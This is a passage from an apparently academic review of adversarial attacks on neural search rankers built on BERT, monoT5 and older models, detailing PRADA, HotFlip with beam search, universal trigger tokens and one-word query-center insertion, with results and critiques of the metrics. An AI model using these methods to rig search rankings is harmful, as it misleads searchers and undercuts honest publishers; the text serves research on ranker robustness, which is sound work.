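In the journal version, Wu and colleagues also ran PRADA as a white-box attack, using the target model itself instead of the surrogate. This raised the success rate from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent on documents, about two texts in 1,800, and from 91.4 to 94.4 per cent on passages, about 54 texts. Karmakar and colleagues later re-ran PRADA as a white-box attack and got a similar result for BERT, with 97 to 98 per cent of passages rising in rank.

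The number of tries is a more likely explanation for why passages gained more from full access than the surrogate's accuracy is. With 50 swaps to test on a document, the attack can still succeed when many of the surrogate's suggestions are poor, but with 20 on a passage, a better gradient makes more difference. On documents, the surrogate's mean reciprocal rank was 34.7 against the target's 38.1, a gap of 3.4 points, while on passages the gap was only 1.2. If errors in the surrogate were the main obstacle, full access should have helped more on documents.

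Full access also led to more edits. The perturbation percentage rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on documents and from 7.8 to 10.2 on passages, or about eight changed words per passage instead of six. More accurate gradients produce more swaps that pass the test, and PRADA keeps all of them. Wu and colleagues treat the white-box success rates as an upper bound for PRADA. Other attacks with the same access could exceed these rates, since PRADA still makes a single pass and tries one synonym per word.

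### Targets that are not cross-encoders

The attacker may not know what kind of model a search engine uses. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues kept BERT as the surrogate and attacked two older neural rankers on the document collection. Conv-KNRM uses a convolutional network to match short phrases in the query and document. Duet matches words directly and also compares separate representations of the two texts. PRADA succeeded on 96.1 per cent of documents against Conv-KNRM and 95.7 per cent against Duet, compared with 96.7 per cent against BERT. For both older rankers, it changed about 3 per cent of the words, or 11 to 12 words.

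Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer between models, so an edit that fools one model often fools another, and that querying the target during word replacement is also important. Given the ablation, the querying may account for most of the result, because PRADA tested every swap on Conv-KNRM or Duet before keeping it. A stricter test of transfer would complete the edits on the surrogate and run the target only on the finished document. Chen and colleagues came closer to this in their runs with a surrogate that had learned nothing from the target, and most of the passages still rose in the ranking.

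### Where the failures occurred

Success also depended on a document's starting rank. On the document collection, PRADA raised 84.5 per cent of documents ranked 11th to 20th and 87.5 per cent of those ranked 91st to 100th. Each of the nine ranges contains 200 documents, so about 31 failed to rise in the first range and 25 in the last. An overall success rate of 96.7 per cent would mean about 59 failures among all 1,800 documents. If the figures come from the same set of attacks, only three or four of the 1,400 documents ranked 21st to 90th failed to rise.

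Wu and colleagues suggest that documents at the bottom of the list may be too irrelevant to promote. Those near the top are probably hard to promote because they must overtake strong rivals, whose scores may lie further apart. Whatever the reasons, the overall success rate depends on the mix of starting positions. Attacking only documents from the middle of the list would have given a success rate of almost 100 per cent with the same attack and model.

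### What the success rate hides

The 96.7 per cent success rate counts any rise in rank as a success, so most of the successes could be rises of a single place, which bring a page practically no visitors. Wu and colleagues do not report how far the documents rose on average.

PRADA's acceptance rule also makes success by this measure easier. One useful swap is enough, because no later swap can undo the gain. The attack selects its edits by the same criterion that the experimenters use to judge it, which is legitimate for an attacker, who cares only about the outcome. The success rate therefore shows that the target model has at least one weak point in nearly every document, but gives little indication of how large the weakness is.

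*EMPRA* (2024), which presents another attack on neural rankers, reports both the average rise and the share of attacked documents that move into the top ten, typically the first page of results. Two re-runs of PRADA give both measures. The document figures come from *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks*, which allowed 25 changed words, and the passage figures come from Chen and colleagues, who allowed 20 changed tokens and reranked 1,000 candidates instead of 100.

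| Texts attacked | Success rate (%) | Average rise (places) | Reached top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents ranked 30 to 60 | 98.3 | 26.1 | 69.3 |
| Last five documents of 100 | 78.9 | 55.9 | 9.6 |
| Passages ranked 51 to 100 | 77.9 | 23.2 | 3.52 |
| Passages ranked 996 to 1,000 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 0.02 |

The last three rows have fairly similar success rates but different outcomes. Among the passages at the very bottom, 68 per cent counted as successes, yet only one of the 5,000 reached the top ten and five reached the top 50. The average rise can also mislead, because it is largest for these passages, at 65 places, but a passage that climbs from rank 998 to rank 933 is still too far down for searchers to see.

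PRADA moved more than two thirds of the documents ranked 30 to 60 into the top ten, which shows that it can do real damage. It moved a far smaller share of the passages ranked 51 to 100 that high. The documents started much closer to the top ten, but the two re-runs also differ in text length, target model and number of candidates, so the results do not show which of these differences mattered.

Some of PRADA's smallest successes may disappear when the reranker runs on a different computer. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, ran PRADA on 50,000 passages, one per query, to build a public collection of altered texts. The attack succeeded on 46,372 (92.7 per cent). They warn that other researchers may find that some of the altered passages no longer rank higher, even with the same target model. A reranker's scores can differ very slightly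 from one graphics card to another, which is enough to reverse the order of two passages with almost equal scores. They think the affected passages would very probably be PRADA's, because its gains in relevance score can be minimal.

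## A few added tokens that move documents across the whole list

PRADA may only replace words with synonyms, which limits how far it can move a document. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) dropped the synonym restriction in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*. Their attack has full access to the ranker and can add or replace up to 20 tokens, using any token in BERT's vocabulary. In one of their two test settings, adding three tokens moved passages from the bottom half of a list of 100 into the top three on average.

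The added text makes no sense to a reader. In one example, the attack put the five tokens "interested", "prefecture", "unless", "gmina" (a Polish municipality) and "relinquished" at the start of a web page. Wang and colleagues accepted this because they also wanted to see which tokens the search would choose without restrictions. They relied on the small number of tokens to make the attack imperceptible, and did not test whether a reader or a spam filter would notice the additions.

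They also ran the attack in reverse, to push high-ranked documents down. Publishers can rarely edit a rival's page, so demotion is a smaller practical threat than promotion, but it tests the same weakness in the model.

### How HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap

The search builds on *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method developed for classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one of the paper's examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news story changed the classifier's label from world news to science and technology.

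The obvious way to find the best swap is to try them all. With about 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary and five positions to fill, that means scoring 150,000 versions of the document in a single round. HotFlip needs only one forward pass through the model, which computes the score, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the score with respect to each token's vector. If $x$ is the vector of the current token, $v$ the vector of a candidate and $\Phi$ the relevance score, the estimated change in the score is

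$$\Delta\Phi \approx (v - x)^\top \nabla_x \Phi$$

This is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.2, 0.5). A candidate at (0.5, 1) differs from the current token by (−0.5, 1), so its estimated gain is −0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.4. A second candidate, at (1.5, 0.2), differs by (0.5, 0.2), so its estimated gain is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. An attacker would prefer the first candidate to promote the document, and would look for the most negative value to demote it.

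The current token contributes the same amount to every estimate, so HotFlip can compare candidates using only the dot product of each candidate's vector with the gradient. A single matrix multiplication computes this for the whole vocabulary. Unlike PRADA, which first moves a word's vector and then looks for a synonym, HotFlip compares real tokens from the start.

Like PRADA's gradients, these estimates are reliable only for small changes, and swaps at different positions affect each other. Wang and colleagues therefore add a beam search from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). The search fills the positions from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on the candidates with the best estimates, for example 20, to get their actual scores. It then keeps the best few sequences, for example five, and extends each of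 them at the next position.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the actual gains are 0.1 for the first candidate and 0.3 for the second. An attack that relied on the estimates would choose the wrong token, while a beam search that tests both would find the better one. A beam search that keeps five sequences and tests 20 candidates for each needs about 100 forward passes per position. Wang and colleagues start with placeholders in the positions they want to fill and repeat the search until the score stops improving.

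A search like this is much more effective when it can use any token. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. Under those limits, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. For attacks on rankers, *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) found that adding text drawn from the whole vocabulary generally works better than substituting synonyms.

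### Attacking one query or all of them

Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the attack. The local attack searches for new tokens for each pair of query and document. The global attack looks for one set of tokens that works for every query in a collection. For demotion, it minimises the average score:

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,d)}\left[\Phi(q, d \odot \mathbf{x})\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the set of tokens and $d \odot \mathbf{x}$ is the document after the attack inserts them. To promote documents, the attack maximises the same average.

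The global version follows the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues, who found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. Such a trigger is more dangerous than an attack on one input, because whoever finds it can share it with people who have no access to the model. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one set of examples and tested them on another. Wang and colleagues describe no such split, so their results don't show how well the global tokens would work on new queries.

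They fine-tuned the target model, BERT-base, separately on two collections. On ClueWeb09, a large crawl of web pages from 2009, they attacked the results of 200 queries. On the MS MARCO passage collection, they used 1,000 development queries and 200 from the TREC Deep Learning track, a yearly evaluation of search systems. They call the whole MS MARCO setting TREC-DL. For each query, they sampled ten documents from the top 50 to demote and ten from the bottom 50 to promote. They call these groups relevant and non-relevant based only on rank, not human judgments.

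### How far the documents moved

A document at rank 10 of 100 can fall at most 90 places, while one at rank 50 can fall only 50. To make such cases comparable, Wang and colleagues divide the actual shift by the largest possible one:

$$NRS = \frac{|\Pi_d - \Pi_{\hat d}|}{|\Pi| - \Pi_d}$$

$\Pi_d$ is the original rank, $\Pi_{\hat d}$ the rank after the attack and $|\Pi|$ the length of the list, which is 100. If a document falls from rank 10 to rank 55, its normalised rank shift is 45 / 90 = 0.5. The formula does not fit promotion. A document that rose from rank 80 to rank 1 would get 79 / 20 = 3.95, but the published averages never exceed 1. For promotion, Wang and colleagues presumably divided by the number of places above the document, here 79.

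The table gives the average shifts as percentages of the maximum, with all tokens added at the start of the text.

| Collection | Tokens added | Attack | Demotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL | 3 | Local | 94 | 97 |
| TREC-DL | 3 | Global | 81 | 89 |
| ClueWeb09 | 5 | Local | 86 | 81 |
| ClueWeb09 | 5 | Global | 84 | 63 |

Documents from the bottom half start at rank 75.5 on average, so they can rise by at most 74.5 places on average. A promotion score of 97 per cent therefore means a rise of about 72 places, which is consistent with the claim that three tokens bring the average passage into the top three. Three tokens also moved high-ranked passages down to ranks 94 to 100.

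In Chen and colleagues' re-run, PRADA raised passages from the same range of ranks by only 23 places on average. The two experiments differ in the ranker, the attacker's access, the position of the edits and the choice of words, so the synonym constraint alone does not explain the gap of almost 50 places.

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues added the same number of random tokens at the start of documents. These moved documents far less, although the paper gives no exact figure. The metric ignores direction, so random tokens would get a positive score even if they raised as many documents as they lowered. The comparison shows that the large shifts depend on which tokens the attack adds.

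On ClueWeb09 they varied the number of tokens from one to 20, and report shifts of 46 for one token and around 80 for five. Both figures are probably percentages of the maximum possible shift, because an average shift of 80 places is impossible. Documents from the top 50 can fall only 74.5 places on average, and those from the bottom 50 can rise no further. As percentages, the figures mean that one token moves a document by about 34 places and five move it by about 60. Seven tokens produced more than 90 per cent of the possible shift, and 20 came close to the maximum. A ClueWeb09 page usually fills BERT's 512-token limit, so even 20 tokens are about 4 per cent of the input.

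The shifts were larger on TREC-DL, even though the attack added fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute this to text length, since three tokens make up more of a short passage than five do of a full page.

The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) concludes from this line of work that global tokens that demote documents appear easier to find than ones that promote them. This was true on ClueWeb09, with 84 per cent for demotion against 63 per cent for promotion, but on TREC-DL promotion was slightly more successful. In both settings the global attack was weaker than the local one because the same tokens have to work across many queries.

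### Why the start of a document matters

Wang and colleagues then tried six positions for the five tokens on ClueWeb09: the start, the middle, the end, random places, and the places where the original tokens had the largest or the smallest gradients. Edits at the start had by far the most effect, even compared with edits at the places with the largest gradients, which is where PRADA replaces words.

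They hypothesize that BERT rankers give more weight to words at the beginning of a document, and they left this for others to test. Closeness to the query could also explain their result, because the document's first tokens come right after the query in BERT's input. Putting the document before the query would help separate the two explanations, but they did not try this.

A ranker could have learned such a preference from its training data. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) found that relevant passages in standard collections tend to occur near the beginning of documents, so models that read only the first part of each document did well. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) examined the same problem within short passages. It measured where answers occur in two question-answering collections and proposed a way to remove the bias.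 If answers usually come early, it is reasonable for a ranker to give early words more weight, but an attacker can exploit this.

No direct replication of the position test seems to have appeared, but several later experiments are relevant to it. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, inserted whole passages, relevant or not, into the top 100 results for 43 queries. One of their rankers was monoT5, a cross-encoder built on Google's T5 model instead of BERT. It moved a document down 9.1 places when non-relevant text was inserted at the start, 4.7 in the middle and 1.9 at the end. BM25, which ignores word order, moved the document down 18.1 places wherever the text was inserted.

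They attribute this to what they call attention bleed-through. Because tokens affect each other's vectors, a relevant sentence may make the irrelevant text after it look more relevant than it is. Relevant text also had its largest average effect at the start, raising documents by 18.1 places, compared with 15.9 at the end. But adding it at the end raised the scores of more documents, about 83 per cent compared with 72 per cent at the start, if ties were rare.

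Other results suggest the opposite for BERT-type models. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) inserted words such as "relevant" one to five times at the start, at the end or at random places. They took these words from a list rather than finding them by gradient search. The start nearly always worked best for monoT5, while BERT-type models generally responded more to words at the end. Well-chosen tokens may have the most effect at the start, while a word that helps only a little may work better at the end, where it does less harm to the rest of the text. Nobody has compared listed words with gradient-chosen tokens on the same model.

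Newer rerankers seem to rank passages about as well when the genuine answer comes late as when it comes at the start. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where the answer occurs in a passage and measured nDCG@10 (scaled to 100). The cross-encoder bge-reranker-v2-m3 scored 93.5 when the answer began within the first 100 characters and 94.5 when it began after the first 500. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a bi-encoder, fell from 85.2 to 71.1. The cross-encoder result also held for passages of 500 to 1,024 words. A model that can find an answer anywhere might still be easier to mislead at the start, so this evidence limits the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues but doesn't refute their measurement.

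### The tokens that kept recurring

The local attack searches separately for each query, but the same tokens kept coming up, even though the queries covered topics as different as "lymphoma in dogs" and "illinois state tax". Wang and colleagues list the five tokens that demoted the top document for each of 40 ClueWeb09 queries, and "acceptable" is among them for 19 queries. It also appears in the set that the global attack found. "Unacceptable" is listed once, so the effect does not seem to depend on whether the word expresses approval.

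To check whether the effect was limited to the start of the document, they repeated the attack on the same documents but replaced whichever tokens had the largest gradients. They conclude that words such as "acceptable" have a negative effect wherever they appear. But "acceptable" recurred for only seven of the 40 queries, so its influence seems to depend partly on position.

Adding the five most frequent demoting tokens from the local attack to all top-ranked documents caused an average drop of 83, compared with 79 for the global attack's tokens. Wang and colleagues report both figures as positions, which is possible only if most of the documents started very near the top. Whatever the unit, counting tokens in the local results produced a slightly better universal trigger than the search designed to find one.

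The promoting tokens are easier to explain, at least in part, because about half of them were words from the query. Wang and colleagues treat this as a check on their method, since adding query words should raise a document's score. It also means that some of the local attack's success comes from ordinary keyword stuffing, though with unusually well-chosen keywords. They did not test the attack with query words excluded, which would have shown how much of the rise depends on them.

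The other half included words unrelated to the query. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" promoted documents for many different queries. On ClueWeb09 the five global tokens were "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes", "Wikipedia" and a misspelt form of "hinduism". Few queries can have contained any of these, yet together they raised documents by about 47 places, 63 per cent of the possible rise. A large promotion therefore doesn't require query words.

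Parry, Fröbe and colleagues also promoted passages with fixed words, using a reranker based on Electra, a relative of BERT. Repeating "pertinent", "significant" or "important" five times at the end of a passage raised it by an average of 25 to 30 places in a list of 1,000, and 71 to 79 per cent of passages moved up. The effect was much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, but the attack required no gradients and no knowledge of the query. "Related" lowered passages slightly, so a meaning close to "relevant" was not enough.

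### Pre-training, training data or the search itself

Recurring tokens might simply reflect a pattern in the training data. Wallace and colleagues found such a pattern in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model classify 99.43 per cent of the implied pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word in the second sentences most strongly associated, statistically, with the contradiction label, so the model had learned a shortcut from the data.

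Wang and colleagues looked for a similar explanation but found none. Their recurring tokens are not frequent in the corpus or strongly associated with the relevance labels. They left the cause to future work. Wallace and colleagues also found that word associations explained some, but not all, of the triggers for models that answer questions about a paragraph.

Words about nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine appeared among the promoting tokens in both collections. Wang and colleagues suggest that this preference might come from pre-training, since both rankers started from the same pre-trained BERT. They also suggest that the fine-tuning data matter, because medical words were especially common on TREC-DL, while words about religion and nature were slightly more common on ClueWeb09.

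To support the second hypothesis, Wang and colleagues sorted the 200 ClueWeb09 queries by hand and counted eight about nature, 14 about ethnicity and about 24 about diseases. They add that queries about cities and hotels bring up many documents related to nature and religion. The counts fit the hypothesis poorly, because diseases were the most common of these topics among the queries but not among the tokens. They did not attempt a count for MS MARCO, whose training set is much larger. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a differently pre-trained model on the same data and check whether the same tokens appear again. Wang and colleagues attacked only one kind of model and left other models and datasets to later work.

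The demoting tokens have a pattern that the paper does not discuss. Many are British spellings or usages, such as "favour", "programme", "realised" and "whilst", and others are terms for administrative areas outside the United States, such as "gmina", "townland" and "rayon". The queries include "kansas city mo" and "iowa food stamp program". The ranker may have learned that pages with this vocabulary rarely answer American queries. That would be reasonable in general, but it does not justify moving a good page to the bottom of the list.

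The search method may also account for some of the repetition. A dot product grows with the length of the candidate's vector, so HotFlip tends to favor tokens with long vectors whenever they point in a useful direction. The same few tokens could then reach the shortlist for many queries while equally effective ones never do. The beam search checks the actual scores, so the chosen tokens do have a real effect, but their frequency may exaggerate how unusual they are. Testing "acceptable" against a large random sample of the vocabulary on the same documents would show whether it is an exception or one of many tokens that can push a page far down the ranking.

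## Attacks limited to a single word

Wang and colleagues mostly added several tokens at once, but two other groups measured the effect of changing a single word. Raval and Verma (2020), in *One word at a time*, replaced words to lower the rank of relevant passages under rankers that predate BERT. Karmakar and colleagues (2026) added or replaced one word to raise the rank of passages under BERT and monoT5. One word was often enough to change a passage's rank, and the size of the change depended on the ranker and on how many alternatives the attack tested.

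### Searching by differential evolution

Raval and Verma attacked three rankers, which they set up to represent each word by the same vector in every context. DRMM builds a histogram of the similarities between each query word and the words of the document. KNRM does much the same with smooth, overlapping bins. Duet combines direct word matching with learned representations of the two texts. The attack is a score-based black-box attack because the attacker sees each passage's score but not the ranker's parameters.

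Raval and Verma tried three objectives. The simplest, A1, minimises the ranker's score $f$ and limits only the number of changed words:

$$\min_{n} f(q, d+n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert n \rVert_0 \leq c$$

Here $n$ is the change to the passage $d$, $\lVert n \rVert_0$ is the number of words it affects, and $c$ is the limit, which was one, three or five. A1 can replace a word with any other, however different in meaning. A2 keeps the same limit but adds a penalty for the distance $D$ between each word and its replacement:

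$$\min_{n} f(q, d+n) + \sum_i D(d_i, d_i+n_i)$$

This turned out to be too strict, so A3 applies the penalty only to words that also occur in the query:

$$\min_{n} f(q, d+n) + \sum_i \mathbb{I}\{d_i \in q\}\, D(d_i, d_i+n_i)$$

A3 discourages the attack from simply removing query words, but it can still turn any other word into something unrelated.

To minimise these objectives without gradients, Raval and Verma used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and error. Each candidate is a list of pairs $(i, v)$, where $i$ is the position of a word to change and $v$ the size of the change. To create a new candidate, the algorithm picks three existing ones at random and combines them:

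$$x_{new} = x_b + F(x_c - x_d)$$

The factor $F$ lies between 0 and 2. Suppose it is 0.5 and the three candidates are (12, 0.4), (20, 0.9) and (10, 0.5). The new candidate is then (12 + 0.5 × (20 − 10), 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5)), or (17, 0.6), so it changes the 17th word by 0.6. The algorithm compares new candidates with their parents and keeps those with the lowest objective. The steps are large early on, when the candidates differ widely, and shrink as the population converges.

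With 500 candidates and 100 rounds, the attack may need about 50,000 relevance scores for one passage. PRADA tests at most 20 swaps per passage on the target, although it also has to train a surrogate.

### How far one replacement moved a passage

Raval and Verma compiled a list of five relevant and 45 non-relevant passages for each of 220 MS MARCO queries. They attacked the relevant passages that ranked in the top five and counted how many non-relevant ones overtook them. The table gives the averages.

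| Ranker | A1, one word | A1, three words | A1, five words | A2, one word | A3, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNRM | 11.5 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| Duet | 8.1 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| DRMM | 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Changing one word let about a quarter of the 45 non-relevant passages overtake the relevant one in KNRM's ranking. For KNRM and Duet, changing one word had more than half the effect of changing five. A2 comes closest to a synonym attack because it penalises every replacement that is far from the original word. Under A2, changing one word still had a clear effect on KNRM but almost none on the other two rankers.

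A ranker is right to lower a passage's rank if the attack replaces the word that made the passage relevant. A1 changed query words in 65 per cent of the MS MARCO passages under DRMM, 11 per cent under Duet and 2 per cent under KNRM. This problem therefore applies mainly to DRMM, although removing an important word that isn't in the query can also make a passage less relevant.

Some replacements change the ranking in ways that are harder to justify. For the query "what can be powered by wind", the attack replaced one word of a passage about wind power with the query word "wind", and DRMM lowered the passage's score and moved it down 12 places.

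As a control, Raval and Verma also replaced a randomly chosen word with its nearest neighbour in the word vectors. On MS MARCO, this lowered between 50 and 67 per cent of the relevant passages by at least one place, but at most 1 per cent by five or more. A1 lowered all the relevant passages by at least one place, and lowered 89 per cent by five or more under KNRM, 87 per cent under Duet and 11 per cent under DRMM. A drop of one place is therefore weak evidence that an attack works better than random substitution.

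The effects were much smaller on WikiQA, a collection of questions with short answers from Wikipedia. Under A1, changing one word moved a passage past only 1.6 to 2.4 non-relevant ones. Raval and Verma suggest that longer passages give the attack more words to choose from. The MS MARCO lists also differ from those a search engine would rerank. Annotators marked only about one relevant passage per query, and the paper does not explain where the other four came from.

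### The query center

Karmakar and colleagues do not search for the word. They compute it from the query alone, before the attack looks at the passage or the ranker. If the query has $k$ words with counter-fitted vectors $v(q_1), \ldots, v(q_k)$, their average is

$$v(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} v(q_i)$$

The query center is the word in the vocabulary whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with this average. It does not have to appear in the query.

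Suppose the query is "cheap flu vaccine" and its three words have the vectors (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 6). Their average is (3, 4). The cosine with this average is 0.60 for "cheap", 0.80 for "flu" and 0.98 for "vaccine". If the vocabulary also contains "inoculation" at (2, 2), its cosine is 0.99, so "inoculation" is the query center even though it isn't in the query. Without that word, the query center would be "vaccine".

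In the second case, the attack is keyword stuffing with a single keyword. Karmakar and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but it is probably common, because each query word moves the average towards itself. For example, if a query has four unrelated words whose vectors have equal length, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the average, so an outside word would need a cosine above 0.5 to be chosen. The average also includes common words such as "what" and "is" if they have vectors, and these may move it away from the query's topic.

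### Where the word goes

The attack has three versions. The simplest inserts the query center at the start of the passage, where Wang and colleagues had found BERT most sensitive. Another finds the word in the passage most similar to the query center and replaces it with the query center. In the clinic example from the first section, it would probably turn "cheap flu vaccines" into "cheap flu inoculation". This version sets no minimum similarity, so in a passage on another subject it may replace a word that has little to do with the query center.

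The most effective version needs full access to the ranker. It uses PRADA's squared gradients to find the 20 most sensitive positions, inserts the query center at each in turn and keeps the version with the highest score. The inserted word may split a phrase, as in "cheap inoculation flu vaccines".

### Results on BERT and monoT5

Karmakar and colleagues used 43 queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track and 54 from the 2020 track. For each query, the ranker reordered the top 100 MS MARCO passages from BM25. They attacked every passage from rank 11 to rank 100, according to *Word Level Attack for Text Ranking* (Karmakar, 2025), the master's dissertation behind the paper, which gives roughly 3,800 attacks for 2019 and 4,800 for 2020. For comparison, they ran PRADA with full access to the ranker. The table shows the percentage of passages that rose at least one place.

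| Attack | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the most similar word | 38.1 | 30.9 | 53.8 | 45.5 |
| Insert at the start | 56.6 | 44.2 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| Insert at the best of 20 positions | 91.0 | 87.1 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| PRADA, white-box | 96.7 | 97.7 | 69.8 | 59.6 |

The paper's headline figure of 91 per cent comes from inserting a word rather than replacing one. That figure is also the highest of three results on BERT. The study's only one-word substitution succeeded on 38.1 and 30.9 per cent of passages under BERT. The dissertation includes a further test on 200 ordinary MS MARCO queries, where the best insertion succeeded 81.4 per cent of the time.

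PRADA's success rate implies that replacing one word with a synonym can succeed more than 38 per cent of the time. PRADA keeps a swap only if the rank improves, so the first swap it keeps must have raised the passage on its own. If the re-run followed this rule, about 97 per cent of the passages contained at least one word that PRADA could replace to gain a place. PRADA may test up to 20 words to find such a word, while the substitution attack of Karmakar and colleagues makes only one attempt.

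PRADA's additional word swaps mainly raise passages further up the ranking. Under BERT, the best single insertion raised passages by an average of 13.0 places on the 2019 queries and 9.5 on the 2020 queries. PRADA raised them by 17.8 and 20.1 places, but changed an average of 8.3 and 9.3 words, or 12.3 and 13.8 per cent of the tokens. One inserted word therefore raised passages about 73 per cent as far as PRADA did on the 2019 queries and 47 per cent as far on the 2020 queries.

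Under monoT5, one insertion did as well as PRADA, with average rises of 11.8 and 8.0 places compared with PRADA's 11.6 and 7.4. It is unclear how many edits PRADA needed on the 2020 queries. The paper gives 3.55 per cent of tokens, but the matching row of the dissertation also contains a similarity of 5.24, which is impossible for a cosine, so some of its figures may be in the wrong columns.

Attacks may succeed less often against monoT5 for reasons other than its design. Karmakar notes that the BERT model was trained on full MS MARCO documents, while monoT5 was trained on passages like those in the test. BERT was also a slightly weaker ranker, with an nDCG@10 of 0.665 on the 2019 queries, compared with 0.700 for monoT5. Chen and colleagues had found that weaker rerankers are easier to attack.

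### What 20 tries add

Unlike the paper, the dissertation includes a version of the attack that inserts the query center only at the position with the largest gradient. This makes it possible to measure how much the other 19 tries contribute.

| Insertion under BERT | Success, 2019 | Average rise, 2019 | Success, 2020 | Average rise, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 56.6% | 8.2 | 44.2% | 4.2 |
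| At the largest gradient | 68.2% | 5.5 | 65.1% | 3.6 |
| At the best of 20 positions | 91.0% | 13.0 | 87.1% | 9.5 |

Testing 20 positions instead of one added more than 20 percentage points to the success rate and more than doubled the average rise in rank. The gradient alone was a poor predictor of how far a passage would move. Inserting the word at the start succeeded less often than inserting it at the largest gradient, but moved passages further on average. If the averages count failed attempts as zero, a successful insertion at the start raised a 2019 passage by about 14 places, compared with eight for one at the largest gradient.

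An attacker who sees the scores may not need the gradient. Karmakar used it to avoid testing every position, which takes longer for longer texts. But an average MS MARCO passage has only 58 words, so a new word can go in 59 places, about three times the 20 that the attack tests. Testing all 59 would be guaranteed to find the best position without any knowledge of the ranker's parameters. Neither the paper nor the dissertation compares the 20 gradient-chosen positions with 20 random ones.

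Trying more positions helped less with monoT5. On the 2019 queries, using the best of 20 positions raised the success rate by only about eight percentage points over inserting the word at the start. The dissertation's algorithm keeps an insertion only if it increases the score, and it added an average of 0.73 words per passage. So in about 27 per cent of passages, none of the 20 positions seems to have increased monoT5's score, compared with about 3 per cent for BERT. The attack probably needed a different word for those passages, but it never tries one.

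### The missing random-word control

Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports what happens when the attack inserts a random word instead of the query center. Without this control, it is unclear how much the choice of word matters, since some successes may come from trying many positions and keeping the best.

The comparison matters most for the simpler versions. Raval and Verma's random replacements moved at least half of the MS MARCO passages by one place or more in the intended direction. Inserting the query center at the start succeeded about as often, between 44 and 57 per cent of the time. The rankers and lists differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that such success rates can occur without a well-chosen word. The average rise is also biased upward, because in the dissertation's pseudocode these versions restore the original passage whenever its rank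 fails to improve. Even a useless word would therefore have a positive average.

As with PRADA's swaps, a weak word could reach a high success rate through repeated tries. If a random word raised the passage at 11 per cent of positions, and the result at each position were independent, at least one of 20 tries would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. In practice, a random word would probably do worse, because a word that fails at one position is likely to fail at the next.

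Parry, Fröbe and colleagues found that apparently neutral words can raise a passage in monoT5's rankings. They tested "information:" as a control for "relevant:", a word from monoT5's prompt. In the base-size model, five copies of "relevant:" at the start raised passages by an average of 64 places in a list of 1,000, and five copies of "information:" raised them by 57. The made-up word "baz" raised passages by seven places in its best setting. These control words did not have the same effect on rankers outside the T5 family.

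Wang and colleagues found that adding random tokens moved documents far less in BERT's rankings than adding chosen ones did. A rise of 13 places is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but measuring the query center's contribution would require testing a random word at the same 20 positions.

### Why the middle of the list is easier to move

Karmakar and colleagues also calculated the success rate for each block of ten ranks and found that passages ranked between about 40 and 80 were the most vulnerable, a range they call a "Goldilocks zone". The dissertation's figures for the best of 20 positions suggest a wider zone. Against BERT on the 2019 queries, the attack succeeded on 82.1 per cent of passages ranked 11th to 20th and 89.3 per cent at ranks 21 to 30. Every block from rank 31 to rank 90 had a rate between 92.4 and 94.8 per cent, with the highest at ranks 31 to 40, just outside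 the proposed zone. The rate fell to 84.3 per cent in the last block. Against monoT5, success was also lowest at the two ends of the list.

They suggest that the scores of top passages are already close to their maximum, while passages at the bottom are too far from the query's meaning for one word to help. The spacing of the scores could also produce this pattern. A passage rises when its gain exceeds the gap to the one above, so passages in a crowded part of the list need only a small gain. Comparing the average gain with the average gap in each block would help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports only the overall gain.

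Other experiments support parts of the pattern. Wu and colleagues had already found lower success rates at both ends of the ranking when they ran PRADA on documents. In the white-box re-run on passages, PRADA was also least successful at ranks 11 to 20, but under BERT it still raised 96.7 per cent of the 2019 passages ranked 91st to 100th, apparently because swapping several words overcame most of the disadvantage at the bottom. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues found that inserted words moved monoT5's top 200 passages less than those ranked 500th to 700th, in both directions. They think that extra text makes little difference to a passage that the model already scores as relevant.

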